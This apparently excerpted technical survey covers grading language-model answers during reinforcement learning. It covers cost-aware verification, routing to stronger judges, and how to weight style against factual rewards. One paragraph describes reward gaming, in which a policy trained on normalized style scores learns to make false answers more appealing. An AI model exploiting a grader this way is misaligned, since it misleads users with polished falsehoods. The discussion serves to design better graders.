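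*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies routing to reinforcement learning. A cheap model compares pairs of answers and passes the uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, and GRPO computes its advantages from both sets of results. None of these three systems searches the web. The closest equivalent for checking facts is the judge from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which searches only when its confidence is low.

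Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when an expensive check is worth its price. Their aim is to find one answer that passes the check at the lowest expected cost. Writing an answer and scoring it cheaply costs c_g, and checking it costs c_v. If h(r) is the probability that an answer with score r passes, the best rule is to check an answer when h(r) is above a threshold τ, which solves

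c_v · E[max(h(r) − τ, 0)] = τ · c_g

where E is the average over newly written answers. The expected total cost is then c_v / τ.

Suppose writing an answer costs 1 and checking it costs 10. Half the answers score high and pass 40% of the time, and the other half score low and pass 5% of the time. Checking is worthwhile only when an answer's chance of passing is above 1/3, so only the high-scoring answers are worth checking. Checking only those gives an expected cost of 30 per passing answer, compared with about 49 for checking every answer.

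In practice, nobody knows h in advance, so Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that generates more answers in each round and checks those with the highest scores. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum if a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. In experiments on competition mathematics, the method cost about three times as much as the cheapest budget chosen in hindsight, and on programming it cost about four times as much. Fixed budgets large enough to solve every problem cost 2.9 times as much as the new method for mathematics and 5.5 times as much for programming. The tests included only problems that the model had solved at least once.

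The method wasn't designed for web search or training. It stops at the first answer that passes, whereas GRPO requires a reward for every answer in the group. Its assumption about scores is also doubtful for factual claims, because a scalar model may prefer confident answers with invented details, and a higher score could then mean a lower chance of being true. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without some assumption of this kind, no method can guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the optimum.

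### Separate graders for style and facts

A developer can combine the two graders, using a scalar model for style and a searching judge for facts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system in which a router decides whether an answer needs a factual check, a check that it followed instructions, or both. The system then combines the results with the score from an ordinary preference model. It beat the other reward models in the comparison, but its average score on the benchmarks was only 72.5%. The experiments used the system to pick the best of several answers and to build preference pairs. Both uses give a policy less opportunity to exploit the grader than reinforcement learning does.

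*RLAR*, whose agent finds a suitable grader for each prompt, used about 80% fewer API tokens than grading everything with GPT-5. It scored 90.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model. The token savings are weak evidence of what checking facts would cost.

The difficulty with combining two graders is deciding how much each should count. The usual formula is

reward = f + w · s

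where f is the factual reward, s is the scalar score and w is a weight. Suppose f is 0 or 1 and the scalar scores in a group span 5 points. With w at 0.1, style can add at most 0.5 and can't make up for failing the factual check. With w at 0.3 it can add 1.5, and a polished false answer can beat a plain true one. Scalar models differ in how widely their scores spread, so a weight that suits one may be wrong for another.

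A small style weight w doesn't limit the effect of style when all the answers in a group have the same factual reward. The factual part cancels out, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the style scores to full strength. If all the answers are false, the policy learns to make its false answers more appealing. Leaving out the division would help, as would counting style only in answers that pass the factual check, although a correct answer that the check wrongly rejects would then lose its style reward as well.

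Li, Wang and colleagues added a small Skywork scalar model, with a weight of 0.1, to their factual rewards. When the only factual reward was the second model's estimate of truth, precision on one benchmark rose from 0.69 to 0.79, but GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to the original model's only 37% of the time. When the checklist carried half of the factual weight, precision was 0.70 and the preference rate was 95%. The scalar score had the same weight in both runs, so it didn't prevent the loss of quality in the first.

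A separate grader for style may not always be necessary. In the binary-reward experiment, a KL penalty alone largely preserved general quality, and Li, Wang and colleagues dropped the scalar score when they started from a model that already followed instructions well.

The table compares the three basic kinds of grader, using the costs of the run described at the start of this section.

| | Scalar | Generative, from memory | Retrieving |
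|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Question, answer, learned parameters | The same | The same, plus retrieved passages |
| Cost per step | 4,096 forward passes | 4,096 written judgements | 4,096 or more written judgements, 16,384 searches |
| Repeatability | Nearly exact | Varies if the judge samples its words | Also varies with the search results, unless the pages are stored |
| Auditability | A number only | Written reasons, which may not be the real ones | Written reasons, queries and passages |
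| Typical error | High score for a fluent falsehood | Plausible argument from a false memory | Wrong verdict from missing, outdated or misleading pages |
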